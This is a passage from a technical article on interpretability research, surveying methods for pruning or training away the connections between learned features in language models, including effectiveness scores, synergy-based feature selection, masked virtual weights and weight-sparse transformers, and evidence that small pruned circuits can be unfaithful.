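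Weights between these two extremes are a mix of helpful and harmful, and their effectiveness doesn't show which are which. This fits the idea that training mostly corrects the connections that do serious damage. Some interference may even be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes networks in which correlated features are arranged so that interference between them reinforces the right signal. A weight that first arose by accident from the geometry of the features could therefore count as helpful.

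The researchers next removed weights in order, starting with those with the least effect, and measured the pruned model's loss on text held back from training.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Effectiveness at the cut-off | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 9.1 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.070 |

A rise of 0.01 nats means that the model gives the right token about 1% less probability on average, and a rise of 0.07 means about 7% less. Guessing uniformly among 4,096 tokens gives a loss of 8.32 nats per token, and the full model's loss is 3.38, an improvement of 4.94 nats. Removing 85% of the weights loses 1.4% of that improvement.

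At every level of pruning, effectiveness was a far better guide than raw size to which connections to keep. It was also better within each family of connections, except the negative weights from features to outputs. So most of the 331 million connections can be removed, including many large ones. But removing 85% of them still leaves 50 million, about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the researchers kept only 1% of the weights, roughly the size of the original model, the predictions were much worse.

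### Nowhere obvious to cut

Turner, Wu and Batson found that a histogram of effectiveness for the weights from "IN" has a single hump. On a logarithmic scale, it looks roughly like a bell curve and stretches over ten orders of magnitude. If functional connections and interference were two distinct groups, the histogram might have two humps, and the gap between them would be the place to cut.

This may be because effectiveness is a product of several quantities that each vary a great deal from one pair to the next. For a weight *w* that leads to an output, effectiveness is ½*w*² times the average of *s*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *s* is the activation of the source. It depends on the size of the weight, how often and how strongly the source is active, and how plausible the target is at those moments. Multiplying such quantities tends to give one broad spread of values, even if some weights are functional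 and others are accidents.

The table shows that the weights are crowded together, with some 50 million between the 70% and 85% cut-offs, where effectiveness rises only about sixfold. The loss doesn't indicate a clear cut-off either, because it rises slowly at first and then faster, with no sudden jump among the reported points. A researcher can choose a cut-off by deciding how much loss to accept, but that choice depends on the researcher's purpose, not on any division in the weights.

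### How many weights help

Effectiveness may be too crude a score, and a better one might leave a much smaller model. To test this, Turner, Wu and Batson used the random sample of 7,765 weights, whose helpfulness they had measured directly over a billion tokens. They wanted to estimate how many weights would remain if they could keep only the helpful ones.

In the sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful on average. Tens of percent of the sampled weights were helpful by an amount statistically distinguishable from zero, which would correspond to tens of millions of weights in the full model.

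The share of 47.6% is weaker evidence than it looks, because weights with tiny effects of random sign would also split about evenly between helpful and harmful, and a billion tokens is enough to make even a negligible effect statistically significant. The two groups differ more in their total effect on the loss, which was about 13 times as large for the helpful weights in the sample as for the harmful ones.

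A more informative measure is therefore how few weights provide most of the benefit. The researchers ranked the sampled weights by helpfulness and added up the positive scores, starting with the highest. The top 2.43% of weights provided 90% of the total, and the top 13.6% provided 99%.

| Share of total helpfulness kept | Share of weights needed | Weights in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.43% | about 8 million |
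| 99% | 13.6% | about 45 million |

Which row matters depends on how much increase in loss one can tolerate. If the total corresponds very roughly to the 4.94 nats that the model has learned, giving up 10% of it would raise the loss by about half a nat, which is a lot. Giving up 1% would raise it by about 0.05 nats, close to what pruning by effectiveness already achieves with 15% of the weights. On this estimate, a perfect measure of each weight's helpfulness would do only a little better than the researchers' existing score, at least if the aim is to keep nearly all of the model's performance.

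The 90% row is more encouraging. Eight million weights is still nearly three times the size of the original model, but that might be acceptable if each one were easy to interpret. However, the estimate is based on only about 190 weights at the top of the sample, and nobody has built the eight-million-weight model. Finding those eight million weights would require measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million.

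### When single removals don't add up

These estimates also assume that the effect of removing many weights is the sum of the effects of removing each one, and Turner, Wu and Batson warn that this may not hold. The output probabilities are one reason it can fail. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, and two weights each add 2 to its logit. Removing either weight lowers the probability to 0.55 and raises the loss by 0.49. Removing both lowers it to 0.14 and raises the loss by 1.85, almost twice the sum of the separate effects, so testing each weight with the other in place underestimates its importance.

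The opposite error is also possible, where a count of helpful weights includes a pair that the model could do without. In the newline feature, position contributes by two routes that nearly cancel. Suppose the direct route adds 4 to the feature's input at some position and the attention route subtracts 4. Removing the direct route lowers the input by 4, and removing the attention route raises it by 4. Either change might do damage, so both weights could score as helpful, but removing them together would leave the input unchanged.

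An exact answer would require testing every combination of weights. *Matryoshka attribution* points out that this takes 2*ⁿ* runs of the model for *n* components, which is more than a billion for 30 weights. The practical alternative is to learn an ordering by removing many weights at once, as that paper did in the toy network. Turner, Wu and Batson didn't compare their scores with an ordering of this kind. They suspect that no way of scoring weights will prune this model much better than effectiveness does, but their evidence comes from removing single weights, so a set chosen jointly could be smaller.

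Even effectiveness takes too much compute to apply to every family of weights in the largest models, so the researchers expect to keep needing scores like ERA and TWERA. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner found that lists of connections ranked by TWERA modestly improved a language model's predictions of which of several similar features would change an output.

### The score or the units

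Turner, Wu and Batson attribute most of the remaining density to the basis, meaning the tokens, features and outputs they drew connections between. A model can require many weights in one basis and very few in another.

Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens that end a word and 1,000 that begin one, and the model has learned that a token of the first kind usually comes before one of the second. Describing this rule token by token takes a million weights, one for each pair. Each weight helps because it raises the probability of a plausible continuation. Pruning most of them would make the predictions worse whatever score was used, and a score that kept them all would be correct. But with one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", the rule takes only one weight, plus 2,000 that assign tokens to the units.

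On this view, interference and density are separate problems. A perfect filter would delete "utions" and everything like it, but millions of genuine weights would remain, each encoding a tiny part of some broader rule. This reasonably explains why so many weights are helpful, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because Turner, Wu and Batson didn't find a basis in which their model is sparse. Some of the density may also come from faults in their units, because several of the transcoder features respond to unrelated things and the four attention heads probably each do several jobs.

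Changing the units would not necessarily end interference either. Some researchers now favour returning to neurons, and others decompose the model's parameters directly, but the parts still have to communicate through the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream, though she doubts it occurs among MLP neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson expect similar interference between parameter components. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has yet tested whether parameter decomposition separates functional connections from interference in a network where the interference is known.

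The two scores could at least help researchers recognise a better basis if they found one, because in that basis the vast majority of weights would be ineffective or harmful, and the helpful ones would be few enough to read. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted much of its effort away from the long-term aim of breaking whole models into interpretable parts, and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

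## Cutting by the effect of removal, and features that matter only together

Removing connections one at a time and measuring the loss takes so much compute that Turner, Wu and Batson could do it only for a sample of weights in a tiny model. In larger models, researchers usually save compute by measuring the effect on one task instead of on all text, and by estimating it from gradients instead of running the model again for every feature.

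Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did both in Pythia-70M, an open model with six layers. Their features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream. Unlike a transcoder, a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the same activations it takes in, as a sum of a few feature directions. Whatever an autoencoder failed to rebuild went into the graph as an error node.

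### Estimating what each removal would do

The method needs a number *m* that captures the model's behaviour on the task. For the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", *m* is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a feature on the first prompt is the change in *m* when the researcher gives the feature the activation it has on the second prompt:

indirect effect = *m*(feature changed) − *m*(original).

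If this lowers a feature for singular nouns from 3 to 0 and raises *m* from −2 to −1.2, the feature's indirect effect is 0.8.

To avoid a separate run for each feature, the researchers estimate its effect by multiplying the change in its activation by the slope of *m* with respect to that activation. One backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all the features. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that if the slope is zero at the point where it is taken, the estimate is zero too, however large the real effect. Marks and colleagues found the estimates generally good but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. They therefore used slopes from ten points between the two activations, a method known as integrated gradients.

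The score for an edge has one more factor. Suppose the source's activation changes by 2, the target changes by 0.5 for each unit of change in the source, and *m* changes by 0.3 for each unit of change in the target. The edge's score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.3. An attribution edge would include only the first two factors, so it could be large even if the target had no effect on the answer, whereas the score here would be zero.

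The algorithm then discards every node and edge whose average effect, ignoring sign, is below a threshold. For a circuit that continues numbered lists, for example by predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3, the threshold was 0.4 for nodes and 0.04 for edges. This task had no contrasting prompts, so the researchers estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero, and *m* was the loss on the correct next token. A 0.4-nat rise in this loss cuts the token's probability by a third, and a 0.04-nat rise cuts it by 4%. The score therefore estimates helpfulness, but only for whole features and on this one task.

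Although the cut ignores the sign of an effect, the finished graph marks in red the features and edges that push towards wrong answers. A harmful accidental connection can therefore survive the cut, but a reader can see that it does harm on this task.

The thresholds are a matter of convenience. For verbs separated from their subject by a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues set the node threshold at 0.1 to limit the number of features they had to label by hand. This left a circuit of 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21, which means it accounted for about a fifth of the behaviour. They measured faithfulness by fixing everything outside the circuit at its average value and calculating how much of the model's performance remained, on a scale from 0 (everything averaged) to 1 (the full model).

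A feature with a high score also may not help on other data. In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They judged 55 of the circuit's 67 features irrelevant to the profession. Many detected gendered names or pronouns, which predict the profession perfectly in those biographies. Removing the 55 features raised accuracy on a balanced set from 61.9% to 88.5%. So whether a feature is functional can depend on which examples the researcher uses to measure the loss.

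### Causes that never reach the threshold

The circuit for numbered lists contains an attention feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in many kinds of sequence. This feature has no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show how the model computes it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, ran the method again with that feature's activation as *m* instead of the final answer. The new graph contains detectors for commas and particular numbers in layer 0, features for lists of numbers in layer 1, and features for increasing sequences in layer 2. These features affect the layer-3 feature, but the original graph omitted them because its test required an effect on the answer.

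Including every local cause would make the graph too large to read. The new graph already had features for citations such as "[@3]", which were common in the examples but probably have little to do with counting.

Two strong edges in a row don't establish that the first feature affects the answer. Mueller compares this to a hiker who sees a boulder coming, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a feature may activate a second feature that supports the right answer, while suppressing that answer by another route. If the two effects cancel, removing the first feature doesn't change the answer.

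### Backups and partners

Even a feature with a direct route to the answer can score zero if another feature can replace it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy network in which two attention heads feed one unit. Each head contributes 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, and the unit receives their total, *x*. The unit computes 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) in the OR arrangement, ReLU(*x* − 1) in the AND arrangement and ReLU(*x*) in the ADDER arrangement, where the second head contributes 1.5 instead of 1 when it is on.

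| Arrangement | Both on | One on | Neither on | Removing one | Restoring one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | −1 or −1.5 | +1 or +1.5 |

In the OR arrangement, removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both destroys the output. A test that removes one head at a time therefore scores both at zero. The gradient is also zero for both, because the total of 2 is on a flat part of the unit's response. In the AND arrangement, the same removal test gives both heads a nonzero score. But if the researcher starts with both heads off and restores only one, the output doesn't change.

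Methods that permanently remove edges during the search find only one of the two OR heads. Removing the first head does no damage, so the algorithm discards it. The other head is then essential, so the algorithm keeps it. The search order alone determines which head remains, and this may be one reason why the circuits of Makou and colleagues differed between runs.

Another option is to score all the edges together. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) gives every edge an adjustable number between 0 and 1, and trains these numbers to keep the circuit's predictions close to the model's while using as few edges as possible. Because an edge's value depends on which others remain, the training favors keeping both halves of an AND pair. But it also favors deleting one half of an OR pair as a backup, because the circuit predicts equally well without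 it.

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference on indirect object identification, a standard test. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". In GPT-2 small, one group of attention heads copies a name to the output, and another group, the S-inhibition heads, keeps the first from copying "John". When the researchers removed 94% of the edges according to gradient scores, they lost some of the S-inhibition heads, which the model needs but which have low individual scores. They kept these heads by using the gradient scores only for a generous first cut and then training the numbers on the remaining edges. The example is clear, but it comes from one task in one small model.

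Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest running the removal and restoration tests together. They label an edge AND if only removal finds it, OR if only restoration finds it, and ADDER if both do. They labeled edges this way for the same task in GPT-2 small, then removed one or two edges into the same component. Removing a second AND edge did little further damage, while removing a second ADDER edge did much more. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but this is weak confirmation because the label already requires a low removal score.

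The labels also made sense, since AND edges usually came from heads with different functions and OR edges from heads with the same function. For example, several induction heads, which continue patterns seen earlier in the text, feed the same S-inhibition head and appear to substitute for one another.

But each test needs its own cut-off, and the labels depend on both. If the removal test keeps many more edges than the restoration test, some ADDER edges will appear only in the removal list and be mislabelled as AND. The researchers limit this by keeping equal numbers of edges from both tests, but this is an assumption about the model that they did not measure. The combined circuits reproduced the model's predictions about as well as ordinary removal circuits did, so their advantage is that they include more of the backups.

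Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown a true OR arrangement in a large language model with both causes active at once, and expected that the effects of most shared causes would add up. But researchers had found self-repair, in which ablating certain attention heads causes later heads that previously did little to take over their job. A single ablation reveals the original head but not its backup, which shows up only when the researcher ablates both.

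Mueller also argues against accepting these omissions to keep the graph small. Models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and a removal test would then systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

### Rescuing features just below the cut

In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) look for features that a pruning score undervalues because they work together with other features. The CLTs they used for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B have about 4,200 and 5,200 active features per prompt, counting a feature once for each token where it is active. Labelling them all with a language model would cost about $100 per prompt, so PIE keeps a fixed number *K* and labels only those.

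The first score is a gradient estimate like that of Marks and colleagues, adapted to features that write to several layers. For feature *f* at token *t*,

*S*(*f*, *t*) = Σₛ (Δ*a* **d**ₛ) · **g**ₛ,

where Δ*a* is the difference in the feature's activation between the original prompt and a corrupted one, **d**ₛ is its decoder vector for layer *s*, and **g**ₛ is the gradient of the task metric at that layer. If Δ*a* is 2 and the dot products of **d** and **g** at two layers are 0.3 and −0.1, the score is 0.6 − 0.2, or 0.4. PIE ranks the features by the absolute value of this score.

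It then reconsiders the features near the cut-off. Let *M* be how much of the task metric a set of features recovers. The synergy between a borderline feature *b* and a feature *c* that is safely above the cut is

Syn(*b*, *c*) = *M*(*b* and *c*) − *M*(*b*) − *M*(*c*).

In the toy network, two AND heads recover 1 together and 0 separately, so their synergy is +1. Two OR heads recover 1 together and 1 each separately, so their synergy is −1. Two ADDER heads have a synergy of 0.

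For each borderline feature, PIE samples eight of the safe features, takes the median synergy and divides it by the median effect of those eight alone. If the result is negative, PIE sets it to zero so that redundant features don't drop below their original rank. It then adds three times the result to the feature's standardised first score, and the features with the highest totals fill the remaining places.

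Using the median makes this a test for features that have synergy with many others. If a feature needs exactly one partner, its synergy with the other seven sampled features will be about zero, and so will the median. Because PIE sets negative values to zero, it raises the scores of features in AND arrangements but not of those in OR arrangements, where features back each other up.

In Llama, one feature that PIE rescued responds to tokens starting with "J". It had a synergy of about +0.16 with a later feature for given names, which suggests that the model uses the initial letter as evidence that a word is a name. Its synergy with a feature for "Jacob" was about −0.38, as expected if the two features supply overlapping evidence.

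Chen, He and Mesgarani tested PIE on completing Python docstrings and on 2,000 prompts for indirect object identification. They measured the KL divergence between the real model's next-token probabilities and those of the replacement network with only the selected features, so lower is better. These are the averages for the name task:

| Model and method | 50 features | 100 features | 200 features |
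|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient score | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| Llama, with synergy | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 |
| Llama, ablation one at a time | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Gemma, gradient score | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Gemma, with synergy | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Gemma, ablation one at a time | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

With 50 features, synergy lowers the divergence on Llama from 1.33 to 1.22, a level the plain gradient score reaches only with 75 features. The gain is almost gone at 100 features and completely gone by 200. This makes sense because a larger set already includes most of the features that synergy would have added. On the docstring task, the gains at 50 features are smaller, 0.04 for Llama and 0.01 for Gemma.

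The gain of 0.11 is also small compared with the differences between prompts, whose standard deviation is about 0.6. With 2,000 prompts, the improvement in the average is probably real, but it is weak evidence that any one graph is better. And 50 features still reproduce the model's behavior poorly. On Llama, they recover only 0.30 of the model's preference for the right name with synergy, up from 0.27 without it.

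On Gemma, ablating features one at a time does about as well as synergy at 50 features, scoring 0.81 against 0.82. But it takes more than 4,000 runs of the model per prompt, and it hardly improves with a larger feature budget. It can rank only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama, because the rest have no effect when ablated alone, and it chooses among those at random. Chen, He and Mesgarani attribute the zero effects to redundancy and to other features compensating for the loss. Rounding may account for some of them, because redundancy would usually make an effect small rather than exactly zero.

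But running out of ranked features can't be the whole explanation. On Llama, the divergence falls by only 0.04 between 50 and 200 features, although an average prompt still has features with a measurable effect at that point. Another likely reason is that ablation measures the effect of removing a feature while everything else is intact, whereas the circuit has to work with nearly everything else removed. A feature with many backups scores close to zero under ablation but may be essential once those backups are gone.

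The larger budgets support this. With 800 features chosen by the gradient score, the divergence on Llama falls to 0.22. On an average prompt, more than 500 of those 800 features must have had no measurable effect when ablated alone, yet keeping them makes the circuit much more accurate. Chen, He and Mesgarani describe most active features as causally irrelevant, because a random selection needs about 4,000 features to match the best 100. That comparison shows that the best 100 matter far more than the average feature, but not that the rest are irrelevant, since the next 700 remove most of the remaining divergence.

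Accounting for synergy doesn't keep every feature in the circuit. On a prompt that begins "Then, Arthur and Ruby had a long argument", one Llama feature responds to the "and" that joins the two names. PIE keeps this feature in the 100-feature circuit but drops it from the 50-feature one, with or without synergy.

PIE also selects whole features rather than individual edges. Each feature's score adds up its effects through all the layers it writes to, so a useful contribution can offset a harmful one. PIE can remove an interference edge only by removing a feature at one end, which also removes that feature's functional edges. If it keeps both features, it keeps every connection between them, including accidental ones.

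### What a weak score can mean

A low removal score has at least three possible explanations: the feature contributes nothing useful, has a backup, or needs a partner that is missing or inactive on the prompt. Mueller recommends testing features by ablating them when they are active and activating them when they are not. If removing a feature changes nothing but restoring it alone to a damaged run recovers part of the answer, that is evidence of redundancy. The opposite pattern, where removing the feature from the intact model does damage but restoring it alone does nothing, is evidence of cooperation with other features.

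A weak score on both tests is better evidence of interference, but some useful features also fail both. Suppose the model can reach an answer through features A and B together, or through C and D together. Removing A leaves the second route intact, and restoring A without B does nothing. The other three features fail both tests for the same reason, so all four look useless. Restoring A and B together would recover the answer, but a researcher would have to find that pair among the almost nine million in a Llama prompt with 4,200 active features.

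A practical compromise is to remove groups of features that seem to do the same job, as the OR edges in GPT-2 mostly did. If removing the whole group leaves the loss on varied text unchanged or lower, that is much stronger evidence that the group isn't functional than finding no effect from removing each feature alone.

Accidental connections can also produce synergy, so synergy can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a feature fires when its input exceeds 4, and it receives 3.5 through a functional connection and 0.6 through an accidental overlap. Neither source activates it alone, but together they do. If the feature makes the right answer more likely on this prompt, the two sources have positive synergy and both connections look functional. On other prompts, the same 0.6 may activate the feature when it should stay off, and a test on one task would miss those errors.

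## Training so that few connections remain

In every method so far, researchers start from a trained model with fixed features and choose which connections to discard. Ordinary training does little to keep the number of connections low. A transcoder's penalty limits how many features are active at once, but each feature can still depend slightly on thousands of earlier ones. Researchers can instead penalize connections during training, so that the network learns to work with few of them. They still have to decide how strong to make the penalty, but the network can adapt to having fewer connections.

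### A mask on the virtual weights

In 2025, Drori tried this on Pythia-70M, the six-layer model that Marks and colleagues used. For each layer, Drori trained a CLT for the MLP and a sparse autoencoder for the attention output, along with a mask that has an entry of 0 or 1 for each virtual weight. If *V*ᵢⱼ is the virtual weight from feature *j* to a later feature *i*, *M*ᵢⱼ is its mask entry and *a*ⱼ is the activation of feature *j*, then the input to feature *i* is

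Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ *V*ᵢⱼ *a*ⱼ.

Two features are therefore connected either on every prompt or on none. The mask also allows tables of weights that the vectors alone couldn't produce. For example, three features in a plane always overlap, but a mask can set the connections between them to zero without moving the vectors.

Gradient descent can't directly train a mask entry that jumps from 0 to 1, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Drori therefore stores an adjustable number behind each entry, squashes it into the range from 0 to 1, and rounds it. The network computes with the rounded value, while training uses the slope of the unrounded one. A penalty pushes the mask's entries towards 0.

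Suppose each connection adds 0.05 to the penalty, and two connections do nearly the same job. Removing either one alone adds 0.02 to the error, but removing both adds 0.20.

| Connections kept | Penalty | Added error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| One | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The mask with the lowest training loss keeps one of the two connections. If we tested the connections one at a time and cut every one with an effect below 0.05, we would remove both. Avoiding this is the main reason to train a mask. But the finished graph shows only one route where the original model has two, as with the edges that Bhaskar and colleagues trained.

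Drori trained the features in two modes at once. In the ordinary mode, they receive the original model's activations. In the masked mode, they receive only what earlier features send through the mask, with attention patterns taken from the original model. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors in both modes, the penalty on the mask, and a term that keeps the masked mode faithful to the ordinary one. If the features were trained only in the masked mode, errors in early layers would corrupt the inputs to later layers, and the features might learn to reproduce the right activations through a mechanism that the original model doesn't have.

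This training should remove positive weights between features that never fire together, because those weights do nothing to reduce the error. It can also keep the inhibitory connections that ERA and TWERA miss. If a negative weight keeps its target from firing, masking that weight would make the target fire and raise the error.

Harmful interference is harder to remove this way, because the error measures distance from the original model's activations, not prediction quality. If an accidental overlap noticeably shifts a later feature in the original model, the masked mode has to reproduce that shift to keep its error low. The mask also doesn't cover the residual stream's starting value, which carries the token embeddings, so every feature can still receive input from every token.

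### Error, connections and memory

Drori varied the penalty to produce dictionaries with different median numbers of connections per feature. Reconstruction error fell as the number of connections rose, but it levelled off above the error of ordinary dictionaries. The masked mode has no error nodes, so mistakes compound from layer to layer even when the mask removes nothing. Pruning therefore doesn't cause the error that remains when the mask is inactive.

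In the run with a median of about 100 connections, many features and their inputs made sense, such as a feature for function definitions and another for capitalised words after "of". Drori hadn't compared them with the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries, but doubted that they gave much more insight and expected a clear improvement only for features with fewer than 20 connections. Many features had also stopped firing. The number was about the same in the ordinary mode as in standard dictionaries trained for comparison, which suggests a basic fault in the training setup.

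A feature may have many connections because the earlier features feeding into it are too narrow. For example, a later feature that responds to animals may need separate connections from "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and hundreds of others, where a single "animal" feature would do. A mask cannot fix this unless the features also change.

Memory is a serious obstacle to scaling. A mask between two dictionaries of 4,096 features has 16.8 million entries, and doubling the size of both dictionaries quadruples that number. For the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the mask would need about 450 trillion entries. Drori proposed training without a mask at first, then using coactivation to choose perhaps 1,000 candidate connections for each feature and storing mask entries only for those. This would save much memory but, like ERA and TWERA, could miss connections that always silence their targets.

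### How many connections the features need

A low connection count matters only if the network still works with those connections. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) score a pair of sparse autoencoders by how quickly the model's predictions change as connections between the two are removed. They estimate how strongly each earlier feature affects each later one, keep the strongest *n* connections, and measure the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the pruned version. Repeating this for many values of *n* gives a curve, and the area under it is the absolute score, where lower is better. For example, if the divergence falls in a straight line from 1 with no connections to 0 with 100, the score is 50, compared with 500 if it takes 1,000 connections to reach 0.

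They also report a relative score, which divides the area by the number of possible connections. The choice of score matters for their own design, the Staircase SAE, in which each layer can reuse the features of all earlier layers, so a feature that passes through the residual stream unchanged doesn't need a new version in every layer. The table compares Staircase SAEs with standard ones across the four blocks of a model with 216,000 parameters.

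| Block | Possible connections | Absolute score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 times as many | 7% lower | 53% lower |
| Second | 6 times as many | 65% higher | 73% lower |
| Third | 12 times as many | 107% higher | 83% lower |
| Fourth | 20 times as many | 126% higher | 89% lower |

In the last block, the area more than doubled, but the number of possible connections rose twentyfold, so the relative score improved by 89%. Fillingham and colleagues warn that inactive features can inflate the relative score and that the absolute score can favour small, densely connected dictionaries. The absolute score seems the better guide for someone who has to read the graph, and by that measure the new design was worse in three of the four blocks. In the MLP parts of the blocks alone, the total area fell by 19%, but the new design was again better in the first block and worse in the other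 three. The 38.7% improvement reported for GPT-2 small is also in the relative score.

Jacobian SAEs, which are trained with a penalty on how sensitive later features are to earlier ones, reduced the total area across the MLP layers by 8.5%. They helped in the two middle layers but did worse than standard SAEs in the first and last.

SCALAR removes many connections at once, so it avoids adding up the effects of single removals. But it counts any change in the predictions as damage, even an improvement. A dictionary with strong harmful interference would therefore appear to need the connections that cause it.

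### Language models with most weights at zero

Masks and dictionaries still describe a dense model whose features share dimensions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained the language model itself to have few connections, using Python code as the text to predict. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense models and gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

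This rule scores weights by raw size, which worked poorly in the one-layer model of Turner, Wu and Batson. It probably works better here because training continues after each cut. If a cut removes a useful weight, the loss rises and the other weights can adjust. The optimiser also keeps computing updates for the removed weights, so a connection can return if its weight grows large enough.

The units in these models are neurons, attention channels and residual channels (the individual coordinates of the residual stream). Each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them. In the undated note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes weight sparsity as a straightforward way to be sure there are no interference weights.

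A stored weight of zero connects nothing, but a neuron that reads a residual channel for one concept also receives any other concept that shares the channel. Gao and colleagues found that concepts in their more complex circuits were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

To find circuits, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as predicting whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they trained an on-off mask, this time over whole nodes, to lower the task loss while keeping as few nodes as possible. They fixed the deleted nodes at their average activation on the training data. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

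The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. Gao and colleagues also got much smaller circuits from the trained mask than from ranking nodes by gradient attribution, at every task loss they aimed for.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The first MLP layer produces a signal that detects any opening quotation mark and another that separates double marks from single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The main components of this circuit have only 41 edges in the whole model, so a researcher might be able to trace it without choosing a task first. The components of a circuit for closing nested lists had 283 edges, excluding some minor components.

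Fewer nonzero weights also make the model worse at predicting code. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has a lower loss and smaller circuits. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, partly because graphics chips work fastest on full blocks of numbers.

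The weights that remain aren't all easy to understand either. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed MLP weights one at a time and had a language model write a rule for where each one matters. To pass, a rule had to account for most of the weight's effect on new text while covering no more than half of all tokens. In Gao and colleagues' model, 15% of the nonzero weights had a rule that passed reliably, compared with 0.4% in the dense Pythia-70M. The effect of removing one weight ranged from more than 0.001 nats to less than a millionth of a nat, so even a model with few weights has some that contribute almost nothing.

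### Small circuits for the wrong computation

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result largely held up. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two language tasks, and two of the three did on a third task, telling questions from statements.

Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. In ordinary prompts such as "when leo ran to the beach, he", the model predicts a pronoun that matches the name. In the nonsense version, the correct answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model had no reason to have learned this, but training the mask still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so the larger size is some warning, but a researcher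 who saw only the 30-node circuit could easily believe it was real.

Circuits for real tasks could be wrong too. In the original model, one attention head attended strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit for pronouns kept this head but none of the nodes that set its attention, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining nodes carried a strong signal only at names. In other circuits, nodes changed roles. One node fired positively on male names in the original model but negatively on female names after pruning.

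The clearest test used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori trained the mask only on prompts where the two people had different genders. On those prompts, matching the gender of the first name gives the right answer, and so does choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender.

The full model was right on 89% of the different-gender prompts and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it must have mostly used the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave almost no probability to the right answer on same-gender prompts, which means they had followed the second rule.

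Normalisation can make a circuit appear stronger than it was in the model. Before the last step, the model rescales its vector to a standard length. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 in the direction of the right answer, and the whole vector has a length of 20. The answer's share is 10/20, or 0.5. If pruning leaves only one of the ten nodes and shrinks the whole vector to a length of 2, the share is still 0.5, although nine-tenths of the support is gone.

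When Drori fixed the rescaling at its original values, the circuits had to be much larger. On same-gender prompts, these circuits did better in one model and worse in another, so this isn't the whole explanation.

These tests are strong evidence against trusting a circuit just because it is small and accurate. They are weaker evidence against Gao and colleagues' own circuits, because Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their averages. Using zeros usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though using them would add about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Drori also stresses that the results count against the pruning method, not against training models with few weights.

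### How much the mask has to reproduce

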